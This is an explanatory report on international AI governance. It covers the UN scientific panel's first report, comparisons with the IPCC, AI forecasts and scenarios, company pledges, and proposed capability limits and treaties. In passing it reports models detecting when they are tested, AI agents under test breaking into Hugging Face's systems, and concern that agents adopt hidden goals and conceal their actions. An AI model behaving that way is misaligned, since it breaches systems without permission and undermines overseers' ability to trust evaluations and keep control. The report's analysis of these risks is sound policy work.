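The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded in its preliminary report of 1 July that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable. The panel also found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

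A few companies in two countries do most of the development. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Meanwhile, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on governing AI, and most of the world's 7,000 languages are barely used in training or testing. When researchers tried machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, it turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

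The panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they can either act before the evidence is clear or wait and perhaps act too late. It took the term from the International AI Safety Report, which it cites repeatedly. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The two reports share a leader and sources, so they cannot count as independent confirmation of each other, though some participants in the July meeting saw growing agreement between them.

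The panel could not say whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, what it will do to employment, how much it helps people make biological weapons, or whether the more than 40 types of governance measure it counted work. It did draw a conclusion about jobs, but from thin evidence. One study found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. Another found almost no effect in Denmark. The panel took this difference as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. But the American figure is for the youngest workers and the Danish one is for workers more generally, so part of the difference may come from whom the researchers studied.

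In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act leaves out the people who build them. The criticism applies less well to the full report, in which the panel writes that private firms decide what data to train on, which safeguards to add and when to release a model.

### The reception in Geneva

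Bengio and Ressa's panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The European Union called for a credible scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Two weeks earlier, a senior State Department official had urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

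In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to get computing power, data and trained people. Most other groups put safety first. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China asked it to treat capacity as a "core issue". Haitao Song, one of the panel's Chinese members, spoke in Geneva about the gaps in developing countries' ability to test AI and set standards, and praised China's work to close them, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Praise for one's own government is awkward from a member who serves in a personal capacity, even if it is sincere.

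The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue saw emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially those of children), and the need for cooperation. The list does not include the panel's warning that people may lose control of AI systems. Governments accepted the panel's report as a common starting point, but they mainly took up the topics they had already come to discuss.

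### Design choices compared with the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Its Bureau, mostly from government nominees | The chair and his team | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
| Government approval | Line by line for summaries | None, but national nominees comment | None |
| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |
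| Company data | Seldom essential | No right of access | No right of access |
| Main funding | Voluntary contributions from governments | British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Time per report | Five to seven years | About one year | Four months for the first, then yearly |

Governments do not approve the AI panels' reports, so a single country cannot remove a graph or block a sentence. This protects the panels from the deadlock that has held up the IPCC's timetable. But governments can also ignore the reports without contradicting themselves, because they never agreed to the text.

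Rich and poor countries disagreed about this when they negotiated the resolution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts, and rich countries refused. (Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had negotiated for the developing countries.) Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes. This would have let critics record their objections but not remove the sentences they objected to.

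All three bodies say they do not give policy advice. At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not called for an international body to test new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work, according to a UN transcript. Ressa said that leaving them out makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Yet the panel does make some recommendations in passing. It writes that "proactive investment is needed" in neglected languages, and it calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The second suggestion could easily look self-interested, because the panel is itself a UN body.

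Critics also doubt the panel's independence from industry. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The IPCC's member governments adopted its conflict-of-interest policy, but the resolution on the AI panel did not settle such rules. Britain urged the members to agree on their procedures and publish them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the report still does not explain how the panel secures its independence. The members' promise not to take instructions is a safeguard, but it does not address the conflict of interest when a member owns shares in an AI company or hopes for a promotion there. The ozone treaty's technology panel also relies on company engineers and requires them to disclose their interests.

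None of the UN panel's listed donors is an AI company. But there are only four, so losing one could seriously harm the panel, as losing US funding harmed the IPCC.

### Four months instead of six years

The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report 120 days later. An IPCC assessment takes at least 15 times as long. Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, with figures that run to May.

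An AI assessment on the IPCC's schedule would be too outdated to describe current systems. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, that length grows 1.5 to 2 times in four months, 3 to 8 times in a year, and at least 380 times in five years.

In return, the panel accepted a narrower report with less checking. Its 40 members cite 386 sources, several of them listed twice, while the IPCC's last report on physical science cites over 14,000. IPCC reports go through rounds of outside review. The UN panel instead held a three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings among its own members, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later.

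Some mistakes suggest that the report needed that consultation. The panel writes that AI tools have brought gains in education where teachers were well prepared, but its source is a 2017 study of a programme that gave laptops to schoolchildren in Peru. The study did not test AI, and it found no improvement in mathematics or language. In the disclaimer, the panel describes its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", evidently meaning "unanimous". These mistakes do not affect the main findings, and the IPCC published its error about Himalayan glaciers despite years of review. But a reviewer who knew the education research would probably have caught the mistake about the Peru study.

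Ressa described the findings as "the minimum we all agree on", because the most contested ones needed the most evidence and negotiation. Climate scientists have also tended to understate some dangers. A government can use such a minimum to learn what is beyond dispute, but to prepare for bad outcomes it also needs to know what a worried minority of the experts expects and why. The panel's mandate covers disagreements as well as consensus, so later reports could include these views.

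The short briefs show the advantage of speed more clearly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants in the July meeting were already discussing the breach on the 23rd, and the panel published an assessment of it on 21 September. The IPCC could hardly have produced anything on a single event in two months. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. It saw poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

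### The case for an IPCC for AI

Ho and colleagues proposed their commission on frontier AI in 2023 to give governments and the public a trusted account of what the technology can do and how to manage its risks. They saw that the commission, unlike the IPCC, would start without a large body of research to review. They suggested that it could encourage such research itself, for example by holding workshops and publishing lists of open questions.

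In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued that one body could not be both fast and politically accepted. They wanted the UN to run a broad assessment over several years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. A separate group of independent scientists would report every year on the risks of the most advanced systems. They warned that a UN process led only by scientists might be less informative about those risks and still fail to win over governments.

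The UN then created roughly what they had warned against, a yearly report written by scientists, with governments having no formal say over the text. The first half of their warning has not come true, since the panel writes plainly about deception and loss of control. The second half looks more plausible after the Geneva meeting, where neither subject was on the list of areas of agreement. But one meeting is little evidence, and much of the influence of the IPCC's first report came from the negotiations that followed it.

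Rishi Bommasani made a different proposal in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). NeurIPS is one of the largest AI research conferences. Bommasani argues that many groups produce evidence on AI and a few summarise it, but none has the job of finding out what researchers as a whole agree on. NeurIPS already brings those researchers together and could start with small trials based on the IPCC's experience. This would involve far more people than a panel of 40, but many of those people work for AI companies, few are experts in law or economics, and governments would have even less reason to feel bound by the result.

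### Private evidence, divided experts and absent powers

AI companies hold much of the important evidence on AI, including how they trained a model, how it behaved in early tests and what their unreleased systems can do. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure CO₂ in the air without an oil company's help. The UN panel notes that even government experts mainly receive the test data that AI developers choose to share. A panel that reviews only published research will therefore learn about some dangers after the companies do. The ozone treaty's technology panel could recruit engineers from companies that wanted to sell substitutes, but an AI company has less to gain from revealing that its new model is dangerous.

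Experts also disagree about AI at a more basic level than climate scientists did when the IPCC began. Physicists had understood since the nineteenth century why CO₂ warms the planet, but nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI system will be able to do after more training. The UN panel says that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but its summary does not estimate how likely that is. Bommasani thinks critics exaggerate how much of an obstacle this disagreement is. The IPCC's practice supports him to some extent, because it rates evidence and agreement separately. An AI panel could do the same, and a minister would learn more from a rating of "low agreement, limited evidence" than from the word "may".

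The hardest objection to answer is that the countries with the most advanced AI may ignore the panel. China voted for the panel and has two members on it, but is also building a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. By August 2026, 29 countries had signed that body's founding agreement. The United States rejects the panel's mandate altogether. Britain's net zero law shows that a scientific report can change policy in one country even when larger emitters do less, and the cut in British emissions helps whatever other countries do. But two countries have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, so a careful decision by Britain or Kenya does little to make a model trained in California safer.

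Those other governments may still gain the most from the panels. The United States and China have their own experts, while most countries cannot assess an advanced model at all. In November the UN panel published a brief on capacity-building, the subject that governments had ranked first. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that tests written with native speakers can show whether a foreign system works safely in their own languages. Whatever the great powers think of the UN, a health ministry could use such tests to reject a translation system that confuses antibiotics with insecticides.

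## Forecasts and scenarios of advanced AI

Climate researchers can compare hundreds of studies because the studies all use the same few scenarios, but AI researchers have no shared set. Governments, forecasters and independent writers have described possible futures for AI, but they start from different assumptions, choose different end dates and rarely measure the same things.

### Stories, surveys and risk models

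Before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the British government published five scenarios for 2030, ranging from AI that disappoints to powerful systems that people struggle to control. In early 2026, the OECD published four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. Officials can test a policy against these futures, but unlike climate scenarios, neither set includes yearly figures that another team could feed into a model.

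The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI summarises it as a scenario in which AI systems reach human level and then rapidly improve themselves. Companies in the scenario fully automate coding and then build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in 2027.

*AI 2027* makes many specific predictions, which its authors can grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027, 21 to 33 months after its publication, would instead happen 32 to 51 months after it, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The 65% figure was raised to about 75% in July 2026.

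A simple model that the group published in the summer of 2026 shows how much such dates depend on a few guesses. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the model takes the speed-up minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals:

Months to automated coding = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

The target is the speed-up at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. If the target is 20, the present speed-up is 2 and the doubling time is five months, AI would reach the target in about 21 months. This falls to 15 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and rises to 33 months if the present speed-up is only 1.2.

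Surveys cover a wider range of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In the panel's first results, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a median forecast alone.

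Formal risk models start from a particular harm, such as a cyberattack carried out with AI. One type estimates how many attacks people attempt each year, how likely each is to succeed and how much damage a success does, then asks how AI changes each number. Another uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to estimate the chance that a risk exceeds a set limit. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare the two types and report on a workshop of 22 experts. (Several of the paper's authors helped to develop one type or the other.)

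The workshop's participants saw validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models describe have never happened. The models also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so many of their estimates are probably lower bounds.

Most of the models also assume that the steps of an attack succeed or fail independently. Under that assumption, an attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has a 3% chance of succeeding. But an AI system that writes good malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If the five steps always succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%.

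### How the forecasts have fared

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

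| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

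On both tests, Todd had expected more than most of the panel. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

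Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last. It did, so they were wrong about several of these measures at once. Most of them were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. *AI 2027* was among the more accurate forecasts, but even it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

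The Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gives distant dates for a much broader milestone, artificial general intelligence. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey defined it as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Combining the experts' median forecasts gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

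Todd's results do not contradict these dates, because a system can solve nearly every problem in a mathematics test and still fail at one occupation. But the panelists' forecasts for the next few decades may well be too slow, because they underestimated progress over the next few months. In the same survey, they forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The medians for the three groups were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within that range.

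### No equivalent of greenhouse gases

Climate scenarios all produce a projection of greenhouse gas emissions over time, but no single quantity drives AI's effects in this way.

Computing power is fairly easy to count, but the same chips produce better models as algorithms improve. Researchers therefore also use "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth as how much more computing power a team would have needed to match a newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute can't be measured directly, and estimates depend on which tests are used to judge whether the models match.

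Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can complete has its own problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, managed at least 16 hours at METR's usual standard of 50%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that was near the limit of what METR could measure. By November, METR was warning that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Epoch AI, a research group, looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, but several curves fitted the data well and it could not settle on a growth rate.

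Jackson and colleagues stress that the harm an AI system could cause depends on who uses it, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves, as well as on its capability. Even a perfect measure of capability would therefore not be enough to measure danger. A scenario would also have to describe access and safeguards, and the effects of all three depend on one another.

### AI that speeds up its own development

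AI systems now help to build their successors. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much this help had accelerated research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. In November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help.

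Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose that half of the earlier growth in effective compute came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for growth in effective compute to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

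Researchers also need computing power for experiments. A common assumption is that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments), so tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra starts from algorithmic progress that is two to three times faster, which takes four to nine times the labour, and settles on about ten times because new ideas become harder to find. If the acceleration leads to further acceleration, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, almost 25 years before the panel's median date for a weaker milestone.

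Staff at Anthropic informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate, but this is weak support for it. In reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) learned little from a staff survey because of its small sample and its framing, and because people judge their own speed-up poorly. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the code was of similar quality, though some of his colleagues disagree.

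METR's estimate is uncertain too. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Scenario writers need that analysis to judge whether progress will level off or keep accelerating.

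The feedback is also a technical problem for risk models. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop in which an effect feeds back into its own cause. System dynamics, the method behind World3, handles loops easily, but the tests of World3 showed that data from years of growth reveal little about when the growth will end.

### When companies read the scenarios

A published scenario can change the events it describes. If a company reads that its rival will automate research next year, it may hurry to do so first, and a government that reads the same scenario may restrict both companies. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but it is unclear whether the scenario changed any decision.

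Governments also respond to climate scenarios, but their response takes decades to affect the atmosphere. In AI, a few companies make most of the important choices and can change course within weeks. Anthropic said the cuts to METR's report were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Including such information in a scenario could make it more accurate but also speed up the race it describes.

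Role-playing can help writers explore these reactions before they publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has run such exercises, including one at a conference in Berkeley. These exercises can reveal a move the writers missed, but they give no reliable estimate of how likely a real company is to make it.

### Building a shared set

As a first step, every team could use the same figures for computing power, spending, access to models and government policy, and calculate the results with its own model. Cybersecurity researchers already share a similar resource, a public catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control. They also want companies to report test results in a standard form. The hardest input to obtain would be the speed of research inside companies. Workshop participants suggested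 sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies, which would protect secrets but leave most readers unable to check the figures.

A set of scenarios that researchers replace every six to eight years, like the climate scenarios, would be useless for AI. Most workshop participants preferred to update a model whenever the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable system, rather than only on fixed dates. The organisers could announce in advance which results would trigger a revision. METR's three-hour result, for instance, would have triggered one in May 2026. The organisers would also have to keep the old versions unchanged so that others could score the original forecasts.

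Even quick reviews lag behind the models they assess. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Forecasting software could shorten the delay. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Scenarios, however, consist largely of conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident, and Alexander considers it an open question how well AI forecasters handle those.

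Comparing work from independent teams would show which conclusions depend on one group's assumptions. Jackson and colleagues favour using several models over a single one, and point out that two models can give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguards first. Independent teams may be hard to find, because few people study AI timelines, they often comment on each other's drafts, and many rely on METR's measurements. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Teams from other countries and professions would help, if they could get the data.

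The set would also need a clear policy on probabilities. *AI 2027* describes what its authors thought was the most likely single course of events, which is different from a median. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, the most likely year, and the other 80% is spread thinly over the following decades. A reader who plans for 2027 will probably be too early. Since the summer of 2026, the group has also stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. That is a reasonable assumption for a scenario, but readers can easily mistake the result for a prediction, as many did with RCP8.5.

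Surveys can blur the same distinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what share of the panel would eventually judge that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described the world in 2030. Its first report presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. But someone who thinks slow progress is 60% likely might expect nearly all the panelists to agree, once 2030 arrives, on which scenario occurred, so the share they predict can differ widely from 60%. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed out the problem.

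Conditional probabilities would avoid some of these problems. Each team could estimate how likely rapid progress is under a stated policy, such as a limit on computing power, and publish its reasons. METR (2025) tried a small version of this in a pilot survey, which asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much progress would accelerate, and what would follow for society, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. A government could combine the teams' estimates with its own view of which policies are likely, so the teams would not need to predict its behaviour. The UN panel or the International AI Safety Report could host such work, though neither has a right to the company data the work would need.

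## Pledges, limits and treaties for advanced AI

Scenarios can help a government decide when AI development should slow down, but no international agreement requires anyone to slow it. So far, governments and companies have made only declarations and voluntary promises. Researchers and some company leaders have proposed shared limits on AI capabilities or a treaty with inspections.

### Declarations and company pledges

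At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to keep discussing it. In Seoul the following May, according to the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments and governments formed a network of AI safety institutes to share information about testing.

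The companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its most serious risks below thresholds they would set themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. To test for this capability, a developer can have novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many succeed.

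People who disagree about how fast AI is advancing can sign the same promise, because it takes effect only when a model crosses the threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of its own tests and faces no penalty for breaking its promise. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British politicians had accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

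The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. It fits on one page and asks companies for four layers of checks, including outside expert reviews and independent board-level supervision, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. President Trump called it "morally binding". It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although it mentions possible future laws.

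About two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for more than audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that a company in the lead and about to sell shares should not be trusted to set the pace. This worry is reasonable because a general slowdown makes it harder for rivals to catch up. But DuPont also stood to profit from limits on CFCs, and those limits were still a good idea. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, which would give lawmakers the final decision.

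### Red lines and the talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning uses and behaviours that would be banned everywhere, with ways to enforce the ban. The organisers' suggestions included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without permission. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, announced the call at the UN General Assembly. Two days later, a White House adviser told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

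Governments have not reached such an agreement, and the deadline is less than four weeks away. Red lines should be easier to agree on than limits on capability, because few governments want to defend letting AI systems copy themselves without permission. But red lines are harder to enforce in time, because an inspector may not be able to tell that a system will cross one until it has.

The United States and China have made a little progress in talks with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while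 the Chinese account called for keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

A channel for incidents could still be valuable, because an AI agent's accidental break-in to a foreign network may look like an attack. But neither government has accepted a limit on what it may build.

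### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits are meant to keep people in control of the future while AI continues to improve. They could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

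As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually came next, then

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

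Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a huge body of text, and publishes OpenAI's own scores even though they help competitors. The most specific warning is in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, if the logarithm is natural), but does not know what they will be. Companies would agree to stop at some limit until they could understand and monitor their models better, for example with a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

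Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. They had gone further on enforcement in a May 2023 statement with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which suggested an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect the most advanced projects (The Decoder, *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*).

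Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But he objects that a limit based on the loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

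OpenAI's own scores support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason before answering. A limit set at GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of that progress. Measurement error may partly explain why the scores barely changed, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and tested on a small amount of text.

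Companies also split text into tokens differently, which makes their models hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens would report a loss per token of 1.0 and a perplexity of 2.7, while one that splits it into 1,400 would report 0.71 and 2.0. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this.

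Deliberate gaming is harder to fix. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could easily worsen its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures are even easier to manipulate. The ozone treaty did not have this problem, because no manufacturer could change how much ozone a tonne of CFC-12 destroys.

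Perplexity does reflect better algorithms, which a count of computing power misses, and it could be one of several measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help outsiders see whether a slowdown was real, but none is an obvious place to set a limit.

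### A treaty with a computing threshold

The strongest proposals would make the limits law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which any company training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit to audits of the model, its security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is conditional in that training could continue as long as the audits went well.

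Their review of earlier proposals shows wide disagreement about the threshold. The table includes two official rules, as well as proposals by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. The figures are numbers of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Proposal or rule | Threshold | Further measures |
|---|---|---|
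| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Above 10²⁴, only a multinational consortium may develop models |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint laboratory may go higher, and nobody above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | None |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Also counts model size and expected abilities |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for developers |
| President Biden's 2023 order | 10²⁶ | Developers report to the government |

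(Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.)

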